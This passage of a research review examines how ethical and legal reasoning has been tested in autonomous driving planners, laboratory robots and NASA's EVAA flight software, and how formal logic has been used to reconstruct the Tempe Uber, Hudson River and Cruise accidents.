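Wei and AbdAlmageed (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework Combining Inductive and Deductive Reasoning for Autonomous Driving Planning*, use logic to influence the car's path. Their planner, NS-Plan, works in four steps:

1. A neural network processes camera images, and its output becomes facts about each object's class, distance, speed and time to collision.
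2. A large language model reads the facts and writes three to six rules, each suggesting an action and a target speed.
3. Clingo combines these with fixed safety rules and selects one action and speed. Avoiding an emergency ranks above precaution, and precaution ranks above legal compliance and efficiency.
4. The decision becomes a set of numbers that influence the shape of the path and the starting speed. A simple physical model of the car computes a path, and a neural network adjusts it.

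The rules concern traffic and common sense, though designers could rank ethical concerns in the same way. But Clingo's decision is only an input to the network that produces the path, so the network could still produce a path that does not yield when Clingo selects "yield". The paper describes no check of the path against the decision.

Wei and AbdAlmageed compared NS-Plan with MomAD, an end-to-end planner, on nuScenes, a collection of recorded driving. NS-Plan's planned paths were on average 0.49 meters from the path the human driver took, compared with 0.60 meters for MomAD. Its average collision rate over the next three seconds of each planned path was 0.07 percent, compared with 0.09 percent for MomAD. In a subset with many turns, the rate was 0.07 percent for NS-Plan and 0.32 percent for MomAD.

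Testing the parts separately makes it harder to attribute any reduction in collisions to the logic. Adding either the solver or the physical model alone raised the collision rate from 0.09 to 0.11 percent, while adding both lowered it to 0.08 percent. These differences are small, and each variant was trained only once.

In tests on recorded driving, the planned path has no effect on what happens next. Wei and AbdAlmageed therefore also let NS-Plan drive 220 routes in the CARLA simulator, where each action changes the scene that follows. It succeeded on 21.8 percent of them, compared with 18.1 percent for MomAD, the network alone.

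### Legal and traffic norms

Several experiments from the past twelve months use explicit norms about what is obligatory or permitted. In *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) study how perception errors affect compliance with such norms, though with a simulated robot arm instead of a car. The arm pushes a cube across a nine-cell grid whose center cell is off limits. They wrote the rules in defeasible deontic logic, in which one rule can override another. For example, a green sign lifts the ban on the center cell.

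A learned model uses a camera image to predict the result of each possible push of a cube, and small networks estimate the cube's position from the prediction. The planner discards any push predicted to break a rule. In 400 runs, the cube stayed out of illegal cells 64.7 percent of the time, compared with about 11 percent when the planner ignored the rules. Adding a safety margin for uncertainty about the cube's position raised compliance to 88.7 percent.

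Waldner and colleagues also ran the planner under the same rules with the simulator's exact positions instead of perceived ones, which separates the effect of perception errors from the limits of the planner. The same comparison would be useful for an ethical planner in a car. The experiment also showed that compliance depended heavily on how a rule was interpreted. "Do not enter the center cell", for example, can apply to the cube's center or to its whole footprint. The predicate AtCrosswalk is similarly ambiguous.

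*Differentiable Modal Logic for Multi-Agent Diagnosis, Orchestration and Communication* (2026) describes a program that learns a norm by observing drivers who obey it. These drivers enter a pedestrian crossing only when the light is green, no pedestrian is closer than 3 meters, and there is no emergency vehicle. About 81 possible situations never occur in the data, so an expert adds one written rule to cover such cases.

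The program also has to assume that every situation offers at least one permitted move. In its logic, a statement is obligatory if it is true after every permitted move. If no move were permitted, every statement would count as obligatory, including both "the car stops" and "the car does not stop".

*Normative active inference* (2025) simulates a car that has to decide whether to cross a solid center line to make way for an emergency vehicle. A siren activates a duty to yield, which overrides the ban on crossing. In both traffic experiments, the program is given facts such as the pedestrian's distance or the presence of a siren, so neither experiment tests whether a vehicle could detect them.

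### Ethical theories in a simulated city

Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021), in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, test ethical principles directly. Their simulated car chooses a route and a speed for each road. They model the task as a Markov decision process in which the program always knows the current state. They chose not to use formal logic because they consider it hard to apply as systems become more complex. Instead, they write each ethical principle ρ as a condition on the car's policy π:

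maximize V(π), subject to ρ(π)

V is the value of the policy, which here depends on travel time. Because the principle is a condition rather than a penalty, the program cannot break it to save time. Svegliato and colleagues tested simplified versions of three ethical theories.

| Theory | Condition on the policy | Example in the city |
|---|---|---|
| Divine command theory | The car never enters a forbidden state | No driving above the speed limit |
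| Prima facie duties | Penalties for neglected duties stay within a tolerance | A limited amount of careless or needlessly slow driving |
| Virtue ethics | The car does only what a moral exemplar did in the same state | Driving slowly where there are many pedestrians |

The researchers calculated how much each principle reduced the policy's value on three trips. With the most lenient tolerance, prima facie duties reduced it by 7 to 19 percent. A version of virtue ethics that also avoided highways and places with many students reduced it by 30 to 94 percent.

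One version of divine command theory and one of virtue ethics worsened the car's performance by the same amounts, 21, 22 and 28 percent on the three trips. Both required the car to drive at the speed limit when there were few pedestrians and below it when there were many. The experiment therefore compares particular driving rules more than ethical theories.

Seven experts in planning and robotics also programmed the same moral requirements in two ways. When they used the ethical framework, the work took 24 minutes on average, and all the policies met the requirements. When they changed the car's rewards instead, it took 45 minutes on average, and most policies either broke the requirements or were needlessly slow. The study is small, but it suggests that explicit principles make programming errors less likely.

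The car receives the pedestrian traffic level, light or heavy, from the simulator, and traffic is heavy with probability 0.2. If a camera mistook heavy traffic for light one time in ten, the car would pass many pedestrians at normal speed on about 2 percent of roads, even under a policy that supposedly never does so. Svegliato and colleagues note that developers could use a partially observable model instead, but did not test one.

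### Distributing risk without symbolic rules

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, build ethics into the numbers that a trajectory planner already uses. Their planner generates many possible trajectories and calculates a risk for each road user:

R = p × H

Here p is the probability of a collision and H is the expected harm to that person, from 0 to 1. The researchers estimate harm from factors such as speed, mass and collision angle, using US crash data. They leave out age and gender. Five principles guide the choice of trajectory:

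- Minimize the average risk.
- Keep the differences in risk between people small.
- Minimize the greatest possible harm, however unlikely.
- Give less weight to risks that people are themselves responsible for.
- Reject any trajectory above a maximum acceptable risk, unless no other is available.

The first three can conflict even when a car passes a cyclist. The table uses illustrative values and ignores the car's passengers.

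| Measure | Pass within the lane | Cross the center line |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to the cyclist | 0.010 × 0.5 = 0.005 | 0.006 × 0.5 = 0.003 |
| Risk to an oncoming driver | 0 | 0.004 × 0.75 = 0.003 |
| Average risk | 0.0025 | 0.003 |
| Difference in risk | 0.005 | 0 |
| Greatest possible harm | 0.5 | 0.75 |

Average risk and greatest possible harm favor staying in the lane, while equality favors crossing the line. The planner raises the greatest harm to a power γ, because that term ignores how unlikely the harm is, and then adds these terms together. With equal weights, the car stays in the lane when γ = 10 and crosses the line when γ = 20. The choice of γ can therefore determine whether the cyclist or the oncoming driver bears more of the risk.

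Geisslinger and colleagues ran 2,000 scenarios in CommonRoad, a collection of test scenes for driving software. Their sources included recorded traffic and handmade scenes designed to be dangerous. They compared the ethical planner with a selfish one, which minimized only the risk to its own car, and a standard one, which ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, the risks to other road users were significantly lower with the ethical planner than with the selfish one, especially for pedestrians and cyclists. The risk to the car itself was similar.

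The simulated accidents gave weaker support, because total harm to other road users was about the same for the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this partly to the small number of accidents and partly to inaccuracies in the risk model.

Like rulebooks, this method uses numbers instead of true-or-false statements, but the experiment did not test perception. The planner accounted for uncertainty about where people would go next, but not about whether they were there. The other road users followed fixed paths without reacting to the car, so the researchers left the responsibility principle out of the evaluation.

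### Running times

A planner that receives new data ten times a second has about 100 milliseconds to process each update. Suchan and colleagues measured how their program slows down as the number of tracked objects grows.

| Tracked objects | Time per frame | Frames per second |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23 ms | 42.9 |
| 10 | 31 ms | 31.9 |
| 20 | 62 ms | 16.1 |
| 50 | 512 ms | 2.0 |
| 100 | 3,996 ms | 0.25 |

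The program processed 33.9 frames per second on the KITTI recordings, fast enough for ordinary street scenes. For 20 objects, the paper's text gives a speed of 30 frames per second, but its table gives 16. At a busy crossing with 50 objects, the program would need half a second per frame, more than the 0.2 seconds that the car near the crosswalk had left for gentle braking.

In NS-Plan, Clingo needs 2.46 milliseconds per frame, but the language model takes about a second to write the rules. The reported speed of 10 frames per second was measured on a data center processor and excludes the language model. For the CARLA routes, Wei and AbdAlmageed had the language model update the rules every 1.5 seconds while Clingo applied the latest ones ten times a second. A car traveling at 50 kilometers an hour covers 21 meters between updates. The update interval followed the simulator's clock, which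 can run slower than real time, so the test does not show that a car's computer could keep up.

These results suggest that logical reasoning can be fast enough when there are few objects and the rules are simple. Neither Kimbrell and colleagues nor Svegliato and colleagues give running times for their programs. The policy for the simulated city could be computed before the trip, but a policy that covers every person near the car would involve far more states.

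### Errors and situations missing from simulation

A network that processes simulated images may make different mistakes than it would on a real street. Dirt on a lens or glare from a wet road appears in a simulation only if a programmer has modeled it. For some of their traffic light tests, Kimbrell and colleagues added artificial noise to the network to make it uncertain, but a rule that handles such noise well may still fail in fog.

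Simulated drivers can also be too predictable. Inferring a red light from stopped vehicles works well if every driver in the simulator obeys the lights, but on a real street a vehicle may have stopped to make a delivery.

Recorded driving contains real sensor errors and real behavior, but usually few dangerous events. The 6,019 nuScenes samples used to test NS-Plan, taken twice a second, cover about 50 minutes of driving. People in a recording also can't react to the planner being tested. If the planner chooses a path closer to a pedestrian, the pedestrian still follows the recorded path, so the test may count a collision that the person would have avoided. It may also miss a collision caused by another driver swerving in response to the planner.

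Simulators can create dangerous events without putting anyone at risk and repeat them with small changes. Researchers could use them to test how an ethical planner behaves when its detector misses the employee on the runway. But researchers first have to think of each situation, and a test with an employee standing in the open would not show what happens when a fuel truck hides that person.

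## Tests on laboratory robots and on aircraft in flight

A simulator can give a planner everyone's exact position, but a physical robot has to find out where people are. In laboratory tests, machine ethics researchers have mostly avoided this problem by supplying the facts themselves. In 2017, NASA engineers went further by flying an unmanned aircraft with software that ranks dangers by the harm they could cause. The software got its facts mainly from maps and navigation instruments and did not have to recognize people.

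### Robots that rescue other robots

Alan Winfield's group in Bristol built a consequence engine, a component that simulates each action available to a robot, scores the predicted outcomes and selects the best action. The group tested it on small wheeled robots called e-pucks. One e-puck had to reach a target without falling into a hole, while others stood in for humans heading for the hole. The first e-puck could save a "human" by driving into its path, which would make the "human" turn away to avoid a collision.

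*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) describes a scoring system in which safety counts as 0, a collision as 4 and a fall into a hole as 10. If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot picks an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it picks the action that is least dangerous for the human, even if that means a collision. The program on the real robots combined the human's safety, the robot's safety and the distance to the target in one weighted sum.

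The robot succeeded every time when it had one "human" to rescue. With two, it rescued at least one in about 58 percent of runs and both in 9 percent. The result depended partly on which "human" moved first and whether the robot had time to reach both.

A VICON motion-capture system, which follows objects with cameras placed around a room, tracked the e-pucks, so the robot did not have to recognize anyone. The experiment shows that a physical robot can predict consequences and act on them in time, but only when another system tracks everyone involved.

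To verify the engine, Dennis and colleagues rewrote it in Java and replaced the laboratory with a simulated grid of 25 squares. At each step, each human had a 50 percent chance of moving toward the hole in the center. The model checker confirmed that the robot always reached its target. It could not confirm that nobody ever fell, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and a human. The researchers then proved a weaker property for each human:

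□ (B danger(h) ∧ B path_to(h)) → □ ¬B fallen(h)

If the robot always believes that human h is in danger and that it has a safe path to h, it never believes that h has fallen. The simulation supplied these beliefs, so they were always correct.

A probabilistic check showed that the first human never fell into the hole but the second sometimes did. The robot's choice of route caused this difference, not its ethical reasoning. It always began by driving to the same corner, the safe square closest to its target, and from there the hole blocked its way to the second human. In a car, an ordinary routing preference could similarly determine whom the ethical planner can later protect.

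### Robots that judge a description

HERA is a software library that lets a robot judge an action by several ethical principles. *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, by Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, describes installing it on a robot called IMMANUEL. HERA takes as input a causal agency model, which lists the possible actions, their consequences and the value of each, what causes what, and what the agent intends.

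In one of their models, a care robot tries to get Mr. Smith to exercise by falsely telling him that it will go to the junkyard if he does not. His false belief (value −1) motivates him to exercise, which makes him healthy (value 5). The utilitarian principle permits the lie because the total value is positive, but the doctrine of double effect forbids it because the false belief is a means to his health. IMMANUEL can then state its verdict and the reason aloud.

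Lindner and colleagues wrote these models by hand, so the robot did not have to work out from sensor data what Mr. Smith believed or whether he exercised. They call this manual work a limitation and want future robots to acquire the models through observation or conversation.

HERA can also assign probabilities to competing models, which Lindner and colleagues use to represent uncertainty about values. In their example, a robot starts with a probability of 0.5 that cakes are good and raises it to 0.8 after someone praises a cake. The same method could represent uncertain facts. In the runway example, one model would include the employee and the other would not. If the detector gives a probability of 0.3 that the employee is there, the program would assign a probability of 0.7 that the right turn is permissible on utilitarian grounds. Designers would again have to choose a threshold.

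The Rensselaer group has addressed faulty perception more directly. Bringsjord and colleagues present two case studies, one with the robot PERI.2 and one with ARCADIA, a program that models human attention and perception. They connect these to their automated reasoners, including ShadowAdjudicator, which weighs competing arguments. Both studies are simulations, although PERI.2 is a physical robot. Bringsjord writes that after three decades in logic-based AI, he can count on one hand the systems that genuinely integrate automated reasoning with perception and attention. If there have been few attempts, that would help explain why so few of these systems have left the laboratory.

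Neural networks have made it easier to give a robot ethical input in ordinary language. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, present a program that can stop a robot arm from carrying out an unethical task. They tested it in simulation, not on hardware. The program uses no camera and reads a written description of the task. A language model estimates the probability p that the task is unsafe, and the program computes a risk score:

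R = 0.6p + 0.2(1 − m) + 0.2V

Here m is the larger of the two class probabilities, safe and unsafe, and V is their variance. If R reaches a threshold, the arm moves to a safe position. The second term raises the score when the prediction is uncertain. But with only two classes, V is largest when the prediction is certain, so the third term counteracts the second.

The model classified about 73 percent of the validation examples correctly. It accepted 419 of the 1,285 unethical examples, about a third. The researchers plan to add vision and test real robots later. Until then, the program can take a person next to the arm into account only if someone describes that person in writing.

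### How run-time assurance works

NASA's Armstrong Flight Research Center in California developed its Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture (EVAA) from a system that keeps F-16 fighters from flying into the ground, so the project started from aviation safety rather than ethical theory. Mark Skoog, who had worked on the F-16 system, led the project.

EVAA relies on run-time assurance, which lets a pilot or a complex program fly the aircraft while a simpler, trusted monitor watches for one kind of danger. A monitor against hitting the ground works in five steps:

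1. It predicts where escape maneuvers, such as a climb or a turn, would take the aircraft.
2. It compares those paths with a map of the terrain and adds a margin for errors.
3. While there is still room to escape, the pilot or program keeps control.
4. Just before that room runs out, a switch gives control to a recovery controller, which flies the escape.
5. Once the aircraft is clear, the switch returns control.

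In one test, a small unmanned aircraft flew at 45 knots with a buffer of 100 feet (about 30 meters). If it were heading straight for a cliff and turned away with a 45-degree bank, it would need about 55 meters to turn parallel to the cliff, ignoring the time it takes to roll into the turn. With the buffer added, the monitor would have to take over by the time the aircraft was 85 meters from the cliff, slightly less than four seconds before impact. A much larger buffer would be safer in theory, but the monitor would then interrupt pilots so often that they might switch it off.

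This division also lets engineers certify the function that normally flies the aircraft to a lower standard, provided they show that the monitor, the switch and the recovery controller work. NASA's *Expandable Variable-Autonomy Architecture Project* gives this as an aim for machine learning components. The arrangement protects only against dangers that a monitor checks for, and only if that monitor receives correct data.

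### Separate monitors and the Moral Compass

A pilotless aircraft needs protection from many dangers. In Aviation Week's podcast *Giving Autonomous Aircraft a Moral Compass* (2021), Skoog said a single program covering them all would become as hard to certify as an AI system. His team therefore gave each danger its own monitor, much as a pilot checks the ground and then looks for other aircraft.

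| Monitor | What it is meant to prevent | Main sources of facts |
|---|---|---|
| Ground collision | Flying into terrain | Terrain map, aircraft position |
| Obstacle avoidance | Hitting a tower or building | Stored obstacle data |
| Air collision | Hitting another aircraft | Position broadcasts, radar |
| Geofence | Entering a no-fly zone | Stored boundaries |
| Forced landing | Coming down in a dangerous place | Stored landing data |

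Two monitors can call for opposite maneuvers. For example, the ground monitor may request a turn away from a hill and toward another aircraft. EVAA resolves the conflict with a component called the Moral Compass. Each monitor calculates how bad the consequence will be if it does not get control, using weights from a set of "rules of behavior". The Moral Compass then gives control to the monitor with the highest number:

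chosen monitor = the i for which cᵢ is largest

Here cᵢ is the consequence of ignoring monitor i. A further component translates the chosen maneuver into autopilot commands.

According to NASA's *Resilient Autonomy Project Develops EVAA Software*, the rules put human safety above property, and property above completing the mission. Skoog's *Trustworthy Autonomy Development & Flight Demonstration* classifies an air collision as loss of life and a ground collision as loss of property. An unmanned aircraft that can avoid only one of the two would therefore hit the ground. If the same software flew an aircraft with people on board, hitting the ground would also cost lives, and the rules would need different weights.

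EVAA also checks whether the monitors are working. *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*, by Hook and Skoog, describes an integrity manager that tests whether each component is healthy and its inputs are consistent. If these checks fail, a second switch lets the aircraft use emergency functions such as a forced landing.

### From the first flights to other agencies

In *Trustworthy Autonomy*, written around 2016, Skoog imagined an emergency call launching an unmanned aircraft that would find an injured person in the wilderness and land with medical supplies. He scheduled the project's first demonstration for early 2017, when the aircraft would use stored data on terrain, obstacles, boundaries and landing sites. In early 2018, it was to fly part of an emergency mission without a radio link or a safety pilot, and to sense obstacles for itself.

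The team finished coding the first version in March 2017, tested it on flight hardware connected to a simulator, and began flying it in May. In one test, a waypoint program, the geofence monitor and the ground-collision monitor took turns controlling a small unmanned aircraft near a no-fly zone and a 600-foot obstacle. The team gave the monitors no information about one another, to see how they would interact. Skoog's slides report that EVAA resolved conflicts between the monitors in flight, but they don't give the number of flights or a success rate, so they don't show how reliably it did this.

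The next phase, Resilient Autonomy, brought in the US Defense Department and the FAA. NASA chose the HQ-90, an unmanned aircraft of about 120 pounds that takes off vertically and can fly for 12 hours or more. Engineers were assembling one at Armstrong in October 2020. Its planned equipment included radar, a receiver for other aircraft's position broadcasts, stereo cameras and microphones to detect air traffic.

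The team planned four software builds. The first only read the sensors, and the second flew an escape maneuver when an operator flipped a switch. The third added automatic avoidance of the ground and other aircraft, and the fourth added forced landings, no-fly zones and other monitors. California's stay-at-home order came as the team was preparing to fly the second build. Engineers switched to simulators at home, connecting the EVAA flight hardware to the flight simulator X-Plane.

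In May 2021, Norris and Warwick reported in Aviation Week's *NASA Tests ‘Moral Compass’ For Autonomous Aircraft* that NASA was running final simulator tests before flying two HQ-90s, with flights expected later that year. NASA later wrote that the pandemic had kept the team from completing its flight tests. It reported that EVAA avoided midair collisions in simulation far more often than proposed standards for small unmanned aircraft would require. NASA also evaluated the forced-landing system, partly by inspecting landing sites on the ground. The system was at least as safe as a human pilot watching the aircraft, but this result applies only to rural and wilderness areas, where few people are on the ground. NASA gave no figures for either result.

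Warwick's *DOD, FAA To Test Trusted Aircraft Autonomy Software* reported that NASA had delivered the software to several other agencies for possible use in military and civil aircraft. NASA said that Alaska's bush pilots and its own air taxi researchers were also interested. By March 2022, Skoog had retired and finished the joint project, according to ICEAA's webinar notice, *Leveraging Multi-Monitor Run-Time Assurance* (2022). He then founded Innovative Autonomy to continue developing autonomous systems.

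Work continued on some parts of EVAA. JPL's *Design and Evaluation of Expandable Variable-Autonomy Architecture’s (EVAA) Intent Manager Interface* (2022) describes work on a display to help people understand what the aircraft is about to do. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System* (2025) evaluates how well the ground monitor for a small general aviation airplane prevents crashes and how often it intervenes unnecessarily. NASA offers the improved ground-collision technology for other aircraft and for pilots' tablets. The ground monitor has apparently progressed further than the Moral Compass. A pilot can use the ground monitor by itself, whereas the Moral Compass is needed only when several monitors compete for control.

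NASA attributed the halt in flight testing to the pandemic rather than a technical failure, so the halt is weak evidence about the limits of ethical software. Certification was a separate obstacle. Loyd Hook, who worked with Skoog, wrote for IO Aero (2023) that outside the military there was still no clear path to certifying increasingly autonomous aircraft.

### Ethical reasoning or a list of priorities

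The Moral Compass only picks the largest number, so there is a good case that it does not reason about ethics. It does not derive a duty from facts, consider an agent's intentions or determine whether a harm is a means to something good. Skoog himself put "morals" in air quotes in the interview and stressed that the architecture does not set the weights.

The rules of behavior express ethical judgments, such as when to sacrifice the aircraft to protect people, and they can vary by place. In the podcast's example, an aircraft flying from the wildlands of Oklahoma into Tulsa adopts the city's rules on privacy and noise. When some people worried that the test flights would disturb wild animals, Skoog wanted to add that concern to the rules. EVAA's priorities can therefore change, although the software applies any given set of rules the same way every time.

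EVAA also resembles the Ethan agent, which chooses the plan with the least grave violation, but Ethan compares complete plans, while the Moral Compass compares dangers. Suppose EVAA controlled the aircraft whose brakes fail on the runway, and had one monitor for people and another for other aircraft. If the designers ranked a collision with a manned aircraft highest, the aircraft monitor would take control. Either turn would avoid the crossing aircraft, so the monitor could choose the right turn, toward the employee. Ethan would turn left, because it would compare everything each route might hit.

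EVAA's later design seems to address this. Skoog's diagram of the second phase includes a list of non-viable maneuvers ordered by consequence, which the software could use to rule out the right turn before the air-collision monitor selected an escape. This would be closer to comparing plans, although the selection would still depend on numbers rather than on a proof about duties. The ethical judgment in EVAA lies mainly in the weights, which people can inspect and change without rewriting the monitors.

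### Why EVAA could fly

EVAA needs only a few facts, most of them geometric, such as whether there is terrain on the predicted path, whether another aircraft is too close, and whether a boundary is ahead. The software can determine these from positions, speeds and stored maps. Engineers can also include position error directly in the calculation, for example by adding ten meters to the buffer if the aircraft's position could be off by ten meters. There is no obvious distance to add when a detector gives "pedestrian" a score of 0.7.

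The software can also prioritize human life without recognizing people. Its rules assign a harm to each type of collision, so a collision with another aircraft counts as a possible loss of life whoever is on board. Relying on so few facts also kept the program simple. Skoog told Aviation Week that the latest version used the same code to avoid aircraft, terrain, obstacles and restricted airspace, and that adding a capability often took only a few lines of code.

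Stored data may not include a crane that went up last week, and it will not include an airport employee who has strayed onto the runway. Skoog's diagram of the second phase includes a monitor called "person avoidance", but the results NASA reported concern other aircraft, terrain and forced landings. If that monitor used a neural network to find people, the network would become part of the trusted safety system. Engineers would have to certify the kind of component that run-time assurance was supposed to let them treat as untrusted.

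## Accident investigations and logical reconstructions of accidents

Laboratory and flight tests have mostly left out the most dangerous situation, in which a vehicle's software misreads a person directly ahead. Accident investigators study such situations after they happen, and their reports often contain enough data to tell whether the failure was in the facts the software had, the rule it applied or the action that followed. The Rensselaer group has reconstructed two accidents in formal logic to argue that a reasoning program could have prevented a death in one and made the same choice as the pilot in the other.

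### The collision in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 70 kilometers an hour with a human operator behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) obtained the software's records from Uber. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

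| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle (radar) | none, not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | other (lidar) | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane |
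| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

Uber's software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a typical goal for its class. It usually assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a lane the goal of following that lane. It assigned no goal to an object classified as "other" and treated it as stationary. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the earlier positions, so it repeatedly treated the woman as a new, stationary object.

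The software mispredicted the pedestrian's path even when it had some history of her movement. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, her classification had stayed the same long enough to provide that history. The software combined it with the goal of following the lane and predicted that she would travel alongside the car, but she was walking across its path.

The software assigned no goal to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing from a person's speed, but only while it classified that person as a pedestrian, which it never did for the woman. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and the company's operators reported encountering people who crossed outside crosswalks. The NTSB concluded that Uber had not adequately managed this foreseeable risk. A duty to give way to pedestrians at crosswalks would not have protected her either, because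 Pedestrian(x) was missing from the software's facts and AtCrosswalk(x) was false in reality.

The last failure was in the software's response. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the object, but by 1.2 seconds that plan no longer worked. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 meters per second squared, with a gradual build-up. When avoiding a collision required more than that, the software withheld braking for one second while it checked the hazard and waited for the operator to take over. Uber had added this delay to keep false alarms from causing violent maneuvers. If braking within the limits still could not prevent the collision after that second, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gently instead of braking as hard as the limits allowed.

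Based on the speeds in the report, the car was about 22 meters from the point of impact 1.2 seconds before the collision, and it needed about 40 meters to stop within Uber's braking limits. With the full braking that police estimated was possible on that road, and 0.3 seconds for the brakes to respond, it would have hit the woman at about 31 kilometers an hour instead of 63.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction by a video she was streaming on her phone as the probable cause. It calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking fully as late as two seconds before impact. It listed Uber's poor safety procedures among the contributing factors.

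### Two reasoners and an adjudicator

Giancola, Bringsjord and colleagues (2020), in *Adjudication of Symbolic & Connectionist Arguments in Autonomous-Driving AI*, argue that automated reasoning could have prevented the death. In their design, several reasoners receive sensor data and each produces an argument for an action. When the arguments conflict, an adjudicator selects the one with the highest level of belief. The arguments use the Rensselaer calculus, whose likelihood levels include 1 (more likely than not) and 2 (likely).

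The reconstruction has two reasoners. The first, r1, reaches the same conclusions as Uber's software. The second, r2, keeps the object's trajectory when the object is reclassified.

| Moment | r1 | r2 |
|---|---|---|
| Radar detects the object | It is stationary (1), so no collision (1) | It is stationary (1), so no collision (1) |
| Lidar detects the object | It is stationary (1), so no collision (1) | It is moving (2) and the pedestrian does not perceive the car (2), so a collision is coming (2) |
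| Shortly afterwards | No need to brake (1) | Need to brake (2) |

Level 2 defeats level 1, so the car brakes. ShadowProver, the group's theorem prover, produced a simplified version of r1's proof in 0.35 seconds and of r2's in 0.32. Giancola and colleagues conclude that braking would have begun 0.35 seconds after the lidar first detected the woman, leaving about 4.85 seconds to avoid her. They say the elements needed to generate the full proofs were "not yet implemented in an automated reasoner".

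The time a proof takes is probably not the main weakness. Within Uber's braking limits, the car had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before impact, so a single proof could have taken up to three seconds. However, a car in traffic would need a proof for every nearby object and would have to repeat these proofs as the scene changed.

The premise that the object is moving is harder to obtain. A program can infer movement from two positions only if it has matched both to the same object. Here the radar had reported a vehicle and the lidar an unknown object, and Uber's software treated the lidar's object as new. The detections were also only 0.4 seconds apart, in which time a person walking at 1.4 meters per second covers about 56 centimeters. At the car's distance of about 107 meters, an error of 0.3 degrees in direction produces the same apparent shift. A real tracker might therefore have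 needed several more readings before it could classify movement as "likely". There was time to collect them, but the tracker has to collect and match the readings before r2 can use the result as a premise.

The premise that the pedestrian does not perceive the car has even less support. No sensor measured what she perceived, and the NTSB could not determine whether she failed to see the car, misjudged its speed or expected it to brake.

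In this case, almost all of the rescue comes from better tracking. Without the retained trajectory, r2 would have the same single observations as r1 and no basis for its level 2 belief. If r1 also had the trajectory, it could reach r2's conclusion, and there would be no conflict between them to resolve.

Two other simulations support that reading, since neither used a theorem prover. After the accident, Uber changed its software to keep an object's history when reclassifying it and to consider that pedestrians might cross anywhere. Uber ran the new version on the sensor data from the crash and reported that the car would have started braking more than four seconds before impact. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* notes that this version contained other changes, so the result does not isolate the effect of tracking. Volvo simulated its standard automatic emergency braking, which Uber had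 switched off during automated driving, and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at less than 16 kilometers an hour in the other three.

The logic offers a readable record, from which an investigator could see directly that the belief "the object is stationary" had led to the decision not to brake. The NTSB worked this out from Uber's data, but it needed the company to supply and replay them.

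A different rule might have helped even with Uber's tracking. For example, designers could have required the car to slow down for any object near its lane that the system kept reclassifying, because such an object could be a person. The published arguments do not include this rule, and an engineer could program it without a logic of belief.

### A landing on the Hudson

In January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549 struck a flock of birds shortly after takeoff from LaGuardia Airport in New York and lost thrust in both engines. Air traffic controllers offered runways at LaGuardia and at Teterboro in New Jersey. The captain judged that he could reach neither airport. He landed on the Hudson River, and everyone on board survived.

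The Rensselaer group used this landing as a case study for a program that has a duty and holds conflicting beliefs about how to fulfill it. ShadowAdjudicator weighs arguments for and against the belief that a runway is within reach, each with its own likelihood level. A planner then looks for a series of actions that fulfills the duty, given the resulting beliefs. Once the runways are ruled out, the planner selects a landing on the river.

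The researchers supplied by hand much of what had made the decision difficult. They used the cockpit recording to write the situation as formulas, and the planner could choose a water landing only if its list of possible actions included one. They regard the choice of the river as creative but give no precise account of that creativity.

The belief that LaGuardia was within reach may have been true when the engines failed and false half a minute later. When investigators later had pilots fly the emergency in a simulator, some who turned back immediately reached LaGuardia. In a run that allowed 35 seconds for recognizing the problem and making a decision, the aircraft did not reach the runway. While evaluating the arguments, a program would have to keep recalculating from altitude, speed and wind whether the aircraft could still reach the runway. If the proof took too long, its conclusion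 could be out of date by the time it finished.

In other respects this case is easier than Tempe. Instruments measure altitude and speed directly, and maps show where the runways are, so the disputed belief depends on a calculation rather than on a neural network's classification. The program would still need neural perception to determine whether boats were in the way.

### A robotaxi that pulled over

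On October 2, 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked but hit her, and she ended up underneath it. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, after which the car was supposed to pull over to avoid blocking traffic. So it drove forward about six meters, dragging her with it.

The action followed correctly from the rule and the facts the car assumed. A model checker could have verified that the car always tries to pull over when it believes it has been in a side collision. This property held during the accident. The rule is sensible after a minor scrape.

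The rule lacked a condition about what the car did not know. Its software had detected the pedestrian before the impact and then lost track of her. Designers could have added a prohibition such as:

¬B clear(path) → F Move(car)

In words, the car must not move unless it believes its path is clear, including the space underneath it. Under this rule, a car that has lost track of a person does not move, whereas a planner that permits any action it cannot prove is forbidden would drive on. The rule still depends on perception, since the car could wrongly believe the space is clear.

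Abduction might have helped here too. A program that tracks hidden objects, as Suchan and colleagues' does for cars behind buses, could have inferred that a person who had just been in front of the car and had not reappeared might be under it. No one appears to have tested this on the recordings from the accident. Cruise recalled the software in its 950 cars and changed it so that a car stays where it is after a similar collision.

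### One faulty sensor

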